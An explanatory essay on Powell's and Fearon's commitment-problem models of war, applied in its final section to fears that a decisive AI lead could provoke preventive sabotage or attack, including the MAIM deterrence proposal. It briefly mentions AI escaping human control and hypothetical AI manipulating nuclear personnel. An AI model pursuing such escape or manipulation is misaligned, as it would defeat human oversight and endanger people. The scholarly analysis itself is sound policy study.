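# Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" and the fear of a decisive AI lead

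## Why states may fight even when nothing is hidden

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from an agreement, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it and nothing can make it comply. Political scientists use the idea to explain wars between states that fully understand each other. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise its rival moderate treatment, but once it is stronger it has little reason to keep the promise. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave this reasoning a general mathematical form, building on work James Fearon published in the 1990s. Since about 2024, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that a country close to a decisive lead in AI might come under attack before it gets there.

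### The inefficiency puzzle

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would end in. The inefficiency puzzle is why they sometimes fail to do so. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual explanations don't solve it. The lack of a world government to forbid war doesn't explain why the two sides failed to reach a settlement without fighting, and neither does the fact that a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses.

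Fearon illustrates the point with two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits would exist even if one side were stronger. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its opponent, and both would do better with any split that gave the stronger side between $60 and $100.

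Some leaders are irrational, and some benefit from wars whose harms fall on other people. Fearon thought both facts were important but set them aside to ask how war could happen between rational states that each act as a single decision-maker. He found three possible answers.

One explanation for war is private information. Each state knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not, and it has reason to bluff, so talking may not correct the other's misjudgments. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia badly underrated Japan's forces. Japan could not easily correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

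States may also fight because the stakes are indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it mattered much in practice, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. The remaining explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides know what bargain is available but at least one of them would not keep it.

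### Why a deal always beats war in the one-shot model

Most of the formal work that followed focused on private information as a cause of war. Powell argues against relying on this explanation alone, starting with a very simple model with complete information, in which each side knows the other's strength, costs and aims.

Two states share a territory worth 1. One is content with the present border, while the other is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than accept that border. If they fight, the dissatisfied state wins everything with probability p and loses everything otherwise, and the war destroys a share d of the territory's value. Fighting is therefore worth p(1−d) to the dissatisfied state and (1−p)(1−d) to the contented one. Before any fighting, the contented state can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

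The contented state knows p, the dissatisfied state's chance of winning a war, and d, the share of the territory's value that the war would destroy, so it knows exactly what to offer. The dissatisfied state will accept p(1−d), its expected payoff from war, and reject anything less. That leaves the contented state with 1 − p(1−d), which equals (1−p)(1−d) + d, its own expected payoff from war plus d. It therefore gains everything the war would have destroyed. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the territory's value, it gives up 0.4 and keeps 0.6, compared with the 0.4 it would expect from fighting.

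The result holds however large the concession has to be. A state that owns nearly everything will give up nearly all of it if its neighbour is strong enough, because it would expect to lose even more by fighting. In this model, war can occur only when the contented state is unsure of p, which is the simplest form of the informational account of war. That state has to choose between a small offer that the other side may refuse and a generous one that it will surely accept, and the best choice usually carries some risk of refusal.

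### Long civil wars, and Britain in 1939

Powell thought that hidden information explained some wars poorly. If each side fights to learn how strong or stubborn its enemy is, the fighting should stop once both sides know. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years and thirty-nine at least ten, according to figures Powell took from Fearon's later work. Using Sri Lanka as his example, Fearon argued that after a few years of war, a government and the rebels know each other's tactics and resolve quite well. That makes it hard to explain the later years of fighting as an attempt to learn more.

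Britain in 1939 fits the informational models poorly in a different way. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might, but need not, be the first step in an eastward expansion. Britain and France made growing concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler, as an uncertain state does in the informational models. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted but less willing to concede it. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the East that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". This can't happen in the one-shot model, because there a state that learns its rival's demands always prefers to meet them.

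One could reply that it was Hitler who was uncertain. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so he may have attacked Poland believing that Britain would back down again. Powell devotes half an appendix to this possibility. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it less than four hours later after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell concedes that the evidence up to the summer of 1940 fits either explanation. He also doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland when he did if he had known that Britain would stand firm, so uncertainty may well explain when the war began.

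Powell bases his claim that war would have come anyway on what happened after France fell. Britain still refused to negotiate, so Hitler ordered an air offensive and prepared an invasion. This is fairly persuasive evidence about Hitler's aims but weaker evidence about how the war began, because the two countries had by then been at war for most of a year. Powell also admits that the whole question depends on a counterfactual. Even on his reading, the case shows only that two states that know each other well can prefer fighting to any deal on offer. He does not apply his own model of shifting power to it.

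In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell called the turn away from informational explanations a research "bet". No theorem rules out private information as a cause of long conflicts, and in some models it produces long delays. He also thought private information probably explains why many wars start, with the opponents who can be bought off settling early and the rest fighting on.

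Powell also removed indivisible stakes from Fearon's list of explanations for war. War over a prize that nobody can split is already a lottery for it, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds without fighting. If one side would win the war with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value, drawing lots is worth p and 1−p to the two sides, while war is worth p(1−d) and (1−p)(1−d). The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize and fight after all.

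### How a shift in power undoes the deal

A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. It starts a preemptive war because striking first gives an advantage and the other side may be about to strike. Powell traced both kinds of war, as well as quarrels over territory that itself brings military power, to the same mechanism, which is clearest in preventive war.

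Suppose the bargaining goes on forever instead of ending after one offer, and the territory yields benefits worth 1 in every period. Both states discount the next period's benefits by a factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient states. All present and future benefits together are then worth 1/(1−δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p today and p+Δ from the next period on, and both states know this. In each period the declining state proposes a division, and the rising state accepts it or fights. A war ends the bargaining, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on, less the share d that the war destroys.

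If the declining state fights at once, it expects

(1−p)(1−d)/(1−δ).

If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for in the first period is to have everything, which is worth 1. From the second period on, it has to leave the rising state at least what that state could by then get from a war, (p+Δ)(1−d) in each period, or the rising state will fight. The rest is the declining state's to keep. Discounted back to today, peace is worth at most

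1 + δ[1−(p+Δ)(1−d)]/(1−δ).

The declining state attacks when the war value is larger. Multiply both expressions by 1−δ and let δ approach 1, so that a single good period no longer counts for much. The comparison becomes (1−p)(1−d) against 1−(p+Δ)(1−d). The terms in p cancel, and war follows when

Δ(1−d) > d.

The declining state has reason to fight if what it gains by fighting at today's odds instead of next period's exceeds what the war destroys. This condition is hard to meet. If war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, the rising state's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single period. If war destroys a third, the increase must exceed 50 points. If war destroys half or more, no shift in the odds is large enough.

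Take p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, and compare a large shift with a small one.

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's value from war now | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rising state's value from war next period | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Declining state's value from war now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Most that peace can give the declining state | 4.24 | 7.12 |
| Result | war | peace |

With the large shift, the declining state attacks, since 5.6 is more than 4.24. Yet the two war values total only 8 out of a possible 10, because the war destroys the other 2. A split of 6.5 for the declining state and 3.5 for the rising state would leave both better off than war.

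The rising state would gladly sign such a deal today. But if it promised the declining state 65 percent of the benefits in every period, then by the second period keeping the deal would be worth 3.5 to the rising state, while war would be worth 6.4. It would therefore demand new terms, and it could credibly threaten war to get them. Giving more at the start does not solve the problem. Even if the rising state gives up all of the first period's benefits, it must still provide another 5.5 in today's value. That would leave it with about 3.9 from the second period on, still far less than 6.4. The most it will actually leave the declining state from then on is 3.6, which is worth 3.24 today. Adding the 1 from the first period gives the 4.24 in the table. The declining state can calculate this too, so a promise of 6.5 does not persuade it.

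In Fearon's reading, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It can have this fear even if neither state is lying or greedy, and it need not expect the rival ever to attack. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its policy could threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to commit to moderation there, but no one could have enforced that pledge once Russia was stronger, and Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy. Fearon stops short of saying that this problem caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

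In the example, the declining state is 1.36 short of what it needs to keep the peace, even though the rising state has already given up the whole first period. If the rising state could borrow against its future and pay the difference at once, there would be no war. Powell mentions that capital markets and help from third parties could ease the problem. Fearon points to another remedy, in which the rising state gives away or limits some of the sources of its new strength. If it could cap its rise at 30 points instead of 50, and the declining state could count on that cap, peace would be worth up to 5.68 to the declining state, just enough to prevent the attack. The rising state would end up with 4.32, compared with 2.4 from a war today.

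### The general condition

Powell's general result drops the details of territory and armies. Write M1(t) for the value that the rising state can secure for itself by fighting at time t, M2(t) for the same value for the declining state, and B for everything there is to divide, now and in the future. From the next period on, the rising state will never accept less than M1(t+1). The most it can credibly offer today is therefore the current period's benefits plus δ[B − M1(t+1)], and this comes to B − δM1(t+1). If M2(t) is larger than that, the declining state fights. Subtracting M1(t) from both sides and rearranging gives

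δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side is the growth, from one period to the next, in what the rising state can take by force. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is the part of the total that neither side could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift in power is larger than this surplus. In the example, the large shift is 0.9 × 6.4 − 2.4 = 3.36 and the small one is 0.48, so only the large shift exceeds the surplus of 2.

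Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already proved a version of the result that covers many kinds of bargaining. He also offered another way to read it, which is to add what the declining state can seize today to the discounted value of what the rising state can seize tomorrow. With the large shift, these claims are 5.6 and 5.76. They total 11.36, so no division of 10 can satisfy both.

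Conflict is certain under any bargaining rules if the condition holds. Otherwise peace is possible, but it may depend on who makes the offers. In Powell's preventive-war model, the declining state makes them. In Fearon's version, the rising state does, and it offers its rival only as much as the rival would get from war. Under Fearon's rules, the small shift of 10 points in the example makes peace worth at most 5.32 to the declining state. That is less than 5.6, so the declining state attacks even though the shift is below Powell's threshold.

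Patience doesn't solve the problem either, because patient states attack over smaller shifts in power than impatient ones. Theorists of cooperation often treat patience as a cure because players who face the same game repeatedly can deter each other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating later, and the threat is stronger the more they care about the future. But that works because their relative strength stays constant, and here it changes. In the example, it takes a shift of about 31 points to trigger an attack when the discount factor is 0.9, and the figure falls to 25 as the discount factor approaches 1.

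Powell found the same structure in models of different kinds of conflict, including coups by a rich elite that does not trust a poor majority to keep taxes low once the elite is no longer a threat. It also offers an explanation for why some civil wars last so long. In Fearon's model, a shock temporarily weakens a government. The government would like to buy the rebels off with control over their region, and it would honour the bargain while it stayed weak. But it will probably recover, and then it would take the region back, so the rebels fight while they have the chance. They may fight even if they know everything about the government's army, because they doubt that the government will keep the bargain once it is strong again.

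## Other forms of the problem, and the objections to Powell

Powell worried that "commitment problem" would become a catch-all label if promises failed for a different reason in every war. He therefore tried to show that one condition, a shift in power larger than the surplus that peace saves, covers cases that look different. In the examples so far, power shifts for reasons outside the bargaining, such as economic growth or an army's recovery. It can also shift because of what the two sides do while bargaining. For example, a state that decides to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, and a state that hands over a mountain pass becomes easier to beat.

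### Striking first

Suppose one state wins a war with probability p+f if it attacks and p−f if its rival attacks first. It prefers a peaceful share x to attacking if x is at least (p+f)(1−d). The rival prefers its own share, 1−x, if that is at least (1−p+f)(1−d). No division satisfies both when

2f(1−d) > d.

This is the condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ. If the states are evenly matched, f is 0.2, and war destroys a fifth of the stakes, each state expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from attacking first. The stakes total 1, so no split can give both states that much. If one state attacks first, it expects 0.56 and its rival 0.24, so both would do better with a split of 0.65 and 0.35. But the rival could get 0.56 by attacking first, so it would not keep to that split. This can happen even if neither state is growing stronger.

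The advantage must be very large. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the advantage must exceed 25 percentage points, the same threshold as for the shift in a preventive war. It must also affect the outcome of the whole war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, doubt that surprise often has such lasting effects. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, but neither attack decided the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev think surprise matters more in single battles, though a single battle can end a war, as when Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami.

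### Territory and office as sources of power

Some prizes make their owner stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. In a 1996 paper, Fearon showed that a state will not always fight over such a prize at once, even though each concession weakens it and invites another demand.

In his model, one state makes a demand in every period, and its chance of winning a war, p(x), depends on the share of territory x that it already holds. If p(x) rises smoothly, the two states never fight. The demanding state always asks for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between fighting and giving in. If c is the rival's one-off cost of war, each new demand xₜ solves

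[1−p(xₜ₋₁)]/(1−δ) − c = 1 − xₜ + δ{[1−p(xₜ)]/(1−δ) − c}.

The left side is what the rival would get by fighting now. The right side is what it keeps this period plus the discounted value of fighting next period, when it will be weaker. The rival can lose a lot of land this way without any single slice being worth a war.

The peace can fail if p(x) jumps, as it might when a border crosses a ridge or a river. Even a tiny concession across that point then brings a sudden loss of strength. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause war between very patient states. That would be alarming, since rivers and ridges are common, but the result depends partly on his treating the cost of war as a fixed sum. As the states become more patient, that sum becomes trivial relative to the stakes.

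Powell reworked the model so that war destroys a share d of the benefits instead. The result then depends on who makes the offers. If the state giving up land makes them, it keeps whatever peace saves, which helps offset its loss. War then requires a jump larger than d/(1−d), or 25 points when war destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the state demanding land makes the offers, its rival keeps none of the savings, and even a small jump can lead to war.

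Powell found a similar problem inside states. Suppose a government has to share some of the country's resources with an opposition faction to prevent a coup, and that winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. Suppose also that the state has even odds in a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes. As a single actor, the state would settle for 0.4 of the stakes, and its rival would concede up to 0.6. But if the faction in office has only an even chance of staying there after a settlement, is certain to stay after a victory, and must always leave a fifth of the state's resources to the other faction, it will refuse anything below 0.64. That is more than the rival would concede, so there is a war. The opposition could prevent it by promising the government's supporters a generous share after a change of power, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. Powell admits that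 his general condition fits this case only roughly, because the model has three players and one period.

### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also described a mechanism that doesn't require a shift in power. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of the weapons that keep the peace. Two hostile states may have to spend heavily on arms for as long as both exist. If one eliminated the other, it could spend that money on something else.

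Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of all resources that the two states spend on arms. When they are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1−d)A,

where A is the gain in the odds of winning from arming for an attack instead of waiting for one. Even if A is close to zero, war is attractive when it would destroy less than the states spend on deterring each other. If each spends 12 percent of their combined resources on arms, a war that destroys a fifth of those resources looks cheap. Both states would do better to disarm, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed.

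President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that the United States could deter an attack by staying ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that bearing the cost of this indefinitely would lead to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. The letter shows that a leader can consider war for this reason even when he expects deterrence to work. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism causes wars, since the United States went on paying for deterrence and did not attack.

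### Whether a rising state would risk it

Economic growth rarely shifts a country's odds of winning a war by 25 points between one round of bargaining and the next. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that shifts this large almost always come from a decision to arm, for example by building nuclear weapons. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, their Yale colleague Matthew Kocher illustrates the argument by comparing Japan and Germany with Iran. The economies of Japan and Germany grew rapidly relative to America's in the 1980s, but neither country chose to build a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran's economy was, if anything, declining relative to America's when Kocher wrote, yet a nuclear weapon would make Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

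When a state's rise depends on its own decision to arm, the threat of attack should deter it from arming. New weapons take years to build, so a rival that sees the programme can attack before they are ready. In the earlier numerical example, a war today is worth 2.4 to the rising state. Staying at its present strength is also worth 2.4, because the declining state has to offer it that much to keep the peace. Arming in plain view would provoke the war, so the rising state would gain nothing and still have to pay for the weapons. On this account, when power comes from investments that everyone can see, a commitment problem cannot cause war without uncertainty.

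If the declining state can't see what its rival is doing, it may attack on suspicion. Suppose it doesn't know whether the rival is secretly preparing a 50-point rise. It can offer 0.24 in each period, which is enough to satisfy a rival that is not arming. Peace is then worth 7.6 to the declining state if the rival is not arming and 4 if it is, while war is worth 5.6 either way. The declining state attacks if it puts the chance of secret arming above about 56 percent, so it may attack a rival that is not arming.

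Debs and Monteiro read the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. The Bush administration mistakenly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake objected that there was hardly any uncertainty, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. One could reply that such a mistake was possible only because Iraq's activities were hard to observe. This answers part of the objection, but in a model with rational states nobody is ever certain of something false. If Lake is right about what officials believed, the case supports the claim that hidden programmes are dangerous more than the model's account of how governments weigh evidence.

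China had acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and Kocher thought the main remaining route to a sudden shift was a navy that could project power around the world. He found this reassuring because the United States could see such a navy coming for decades and would be well placed to deter it. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and there has been no war. Evidently, states can arm visibly in peace when they do so gradually or when attacking them would bring heavy losses. Debs and Monteiro's argument is weakest for investments that outsiders find hard to observe, which may include AI programmes.

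In his handbook chapter, Powell accepted that the very large shifts in power his condition requires might seem "substantively suspect". States decide how much to spend on arms, so a state hit by an economic shock can often protect its military strength by cutting something else. He called for models in which states choose their own power. But he also pointed out that a third party can shift the balance of power by changing sides. Threatening the state that benefits would do little to prevent this, because that state may not have chosen it.

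He supported this with a study of how civil wars end, in which Fearon and David Laitin examined in detail 30 wars chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting, and most of these changes did not seem to be responses to events in the war. This shows that large shifts can come from outside, but because the study concerns how wars end, it is weaker evidence about whether such shifts start them.

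### Slow shifts, and ways to slow a rival

Colin Krainin objects that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they add up. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it leaves out losses that build up over many periods. War can therefore happen even when the condition does not hold.

The numerical example shows why. The rising state's chance of winning climbs from 30 to 80 percent in five steps of 10 points, and the states are very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. Everything in dispute is worth 100, and war today is worth 24 to the rising state and 56 to the declining state, which leaves a surplus of 20. The first step increases what the rising state can take by force by only 7.7 after discounting, which is less than the surplus, so Powell's condition does not hold. But in five periods the rising state will be able to take 64 by force, which is worth about 61 today.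 Peace can therefore give the declining state at most about 39, less than the 56 it gets from war now, so it attacks.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the same slow rise would not cause war, because the later losses would count for less. Whether a rise causes war depends on how fast power shifts compared with how far ahead the states look. A period in these models is the time between one offer and the next. If states can renegotiate every month, almost any real shift is small from one period to the next, but they may still care a great deal about where they will be in ten years. Economic growth could then matter more than Debs and Monteiro allow.

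Leventoğlu and Slantchev had taken the opposite view of slow shifts. Citing Fearon's 1996 model, they argued that if the two sides can adjust their terms along the way, the rising state will extract small concessions without war. But in that model the demanding state gains strength only through the concessions it receives, so it can keep each demand small enough for its rival to accept. A state whose economy is growing has no such control over how fast it rises, unless it holds itself back.

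Schram showed in 2021 that a declining state can sometimes avoid a full war by using low-level conflict, which he calls "hassling", to slow its rival's rise. In the original example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a single large shift, a 50-point rise leads to war. If sabotage or harassment held the rise to 20 points, peace would be worth up to 6.4 to the declining state, compared with 5.6 from war. It would prefer hassling as long as this reduced its payoff by less than 0.8. Hassling is still wasteful, and the declining state must know how to slow its rival without provoking the war it wants to avoid.

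Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a related kind of wasteful peace in which the rising state delays removing a trade barrier. Removing it would enlarge the market that the two states are bargaining over, but a larger market is also a bigger prize for the winner of a trade war. If the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning, a market worth 10 makes war worth 7 to it before costs. If the barrier cuts the market to 6, war is worth only 4.2. Keeping the barrier for a while can therefore prevent an attack, even though it doesn't slow the shift in power.

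This works only if the barrier would do enough damage to the market after a war, and if the rising state prefers peace with a poorer market to a war over a richer one. The model also assumes that a war would make the barrier permanent, an assumption its authors admit may seem too strong.

Liu and Wen apply the model to trade between the United States and China. The two countries mostly cooperated while trade barriers were high. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, trade grew enormously, and in 2018 the Trump administration began a trade war. This sequence fits the model, but they also name three other reasons for the earlier calm: the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, the shift in power was still moderate, and many Americans expected a richer China to become democratic. We can't tell from a single case how much the trade barriers contributed.

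### How such wars end

If states fight because they can't trust each other's promises, it is unclear why they ever stop. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that a theory of war should explain both why the fighting starts and how it removes the cause. In Powell's preventive-war model, war removes the commitment problem because the winner takes everything. But 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. If the two sides could make peace while the commitment problem remained, it is hard to see how that problem caused the war.

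They answer that fighting destroys what makes an attack tempting. In their model, two sides bargain and then decide whether to fight. Both lose resources in each battle, and one may collapse, in which case the other takes everything that is left. If only one side attacks, the side it surprises bears the whole risk of collapse. Peace therefore requires each side to believe that a surprise attack would lead to a long and destructive war. But both know that they would make peace at the next opportunity, so neither can credibly threaten to keep fighting after that.

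They give an example in which each side starts with 30 units of resources and the prize is worth 12. A battle costs each side 1 unit and has an 18 percent chance of ending in a collapse. If neither side collapses, they fight twelve battles and make peace in the thirteenth period, when 48 of the original 72 units are left.

In the twelfth period, an equal split would give each side 25, but a surprise attack is worth about 28. If the attack failed to finish the enemy, the two sides would make peace one period later. In the thirteenth period, a split gives each side 24 and a surprise attack is worth slightly less, because the next opportunity for peace would not come until the twentieth period. By then each side has less than it started with, and would have done better to concede the prize at the beginning. At each point both sides compare only future gains and losses, so neither is being irrational.

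The example shows that two fully informed states can fight and then settle, but it does less to explain why so many wars end that way. With an 18 percent chance of collapse in each battle, the two sides reach the thirteenth period only about 9 percent of the time, and otherwise one of them wins outright. The numbers are only illustrative, so this does not refute the model, but the 67 wars still need an explanation.

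The model also deals with the temptation to attack by surprise, and its lesson may not apply to a state that is growing stronger for other reasons. A limited preventive war could solve that problem more directly by destroying whatever was about to make the rival stronger. Powell treats the model as another application of his logic. That is fair as an account of how the war begins, but it doesn't answer the question of how the war ends.

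### Evidence from politics at home

The strongest statistical evidence that Powell cites for his mechanism comes from American state legislatures. A line-item veto lets a governor strike out individual parts of a budget, which makes existing policies harder to change. A party that usually wins the governorship has reason to give the governor this power if it controls the legislature but expects to lose it. Rui de Figueiredo found support for this prediction. In a second study, he and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose strict procedures on state agencies when they expected their control of the legislature to be temporary. Such measures make policy more rigid but protect it from the next majority.

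These studies suggest that politicians do accept waste to protect themselves from a coming loss of power. Powell was careful about how far to extend them. In a legislature, a few seats can turn a minority into a majority, so the source of a large, sudden shift is obvious. Armies and economies have no such legal threshold. Powell ended the chapter by calling the empirical importance of shifting power an "open question".

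## The argument from a decisive AI lead to a preventive attack

Few shifts in power are large and sudden enough to meet Powell's condition, but some writers on AI expect the technology to produce one. They describe a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder can secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. This lead would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Once one state had automated AI research, even a small lead might grow quickly, and the state could then use its AI to design new weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the resulting advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

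The argument that a rival may attack first has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its rivals would see this coming.
3. The leading state could not bind itself to restraint, meaning a policy of not using its lead to threaten the survival of other states.
4. An attack could stop the leader at a cost the attacker could bear.

In Powell's model, the leader is the rising state and the rival is the declining state. The premise about restraint is the commitment problem. The other three premises depend on facts about AI, intelligence gathering and weapons.

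### A reason not to race

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence say that the first state to have it will dominate the rest, so the United States must get there before China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring this dominance, but conclude that the United States should not race. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia have good reason to fear an American project and might attack it before it was finished.

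They consider three ways the leader might avoid this risk, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but a project of this size would use too much energy, equipment and staff to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. Better protection against spies does not solve the problem, because if rivals can steal the leader's models, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

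Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. A state that expected to win without provoking a war or losing control of its AI might value that outcome at more than 10, and it would then race even against a rival it trusted to hold back.

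The argument works against people who want to race because they think the lead would be decisive. It doesn't show that the lead would be decisive, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim that it does. They admit that a full nuclear war would threaten the attacker as much as the leader's AI would. So their case depends on a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, that neither side escalates. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind in AI regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players didn't face real retaliation.

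### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear and try to base a stable arrangement on it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang heads AI at Meta. They predict that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and escalate to physical strikes on them or their power supply. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They hope a leading state will hold back if it expects sabotage, much as Debs and Monteiro expect a state not to arm in plain view of a stronger rival.

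*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), explains how it differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, to escalate in steps, and to let each other verify what their projects are doing.

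Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the leading state to spend money on protection and push it towards less risky methods, though this is a more modest benefit than stopping the project. They also say that if the leading state pressed on, it would confirm its rivals' fears, and the danger of war would then be greatest.

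Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough personal estimates of the odds of each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war also at 60 percent. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of the first two is 42 percent, but this is not the chance of war, because the sabotage could consist of cyberattacks or covert damage.

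### Would the lead be decisive?

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would let its first owner dominate other nuclear powers. His chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, bases this argument on the secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. America's far larger arsenal has not enabled it to force the North Korean government to give those weapons up. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless the AGI also made the rival's weapons useless, either through a first strike that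 destroyed them or through a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. If a strike depended on a thousand independent steps that each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 percent. The defender could use decoys to make the task harder and disconnect its command systems from outside networks to protect them from hacking. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily.

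A threatened state could get around a nearly perfect missile defence by smuggling small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities or hiding weapons on the seabed. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon does think AGI could help a state take less vital territory and might improve a first strike's odds of success until the other side adapted. He expects this to lead to costly and dangerous arms racing more than to a planned attack.

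Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident. Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence we can't yet conceive of. They answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

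The point about viruses comes in their discussion of AI that escapes human control, a problem on which Fearon says he has no considered view. It only partly answers what he says about nuclear weapons, because some of the obstacles he describes, such as the lack of a realistic test, would remain even if the attacker were more intelligent. But it is a good reason not to be certain. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people who run the nuclear forces, though he thinks this fanciful. His argument makes a decisive lead seem much less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a rival might attack because it wrongly believed in one.

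The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and Delaney and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether either could build a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that fully automated its AI research might speed it up enough to leave its rivals far behind.

China also has less computing power than the United States. Delaney notes that this could keep China behind even if both had the same models.

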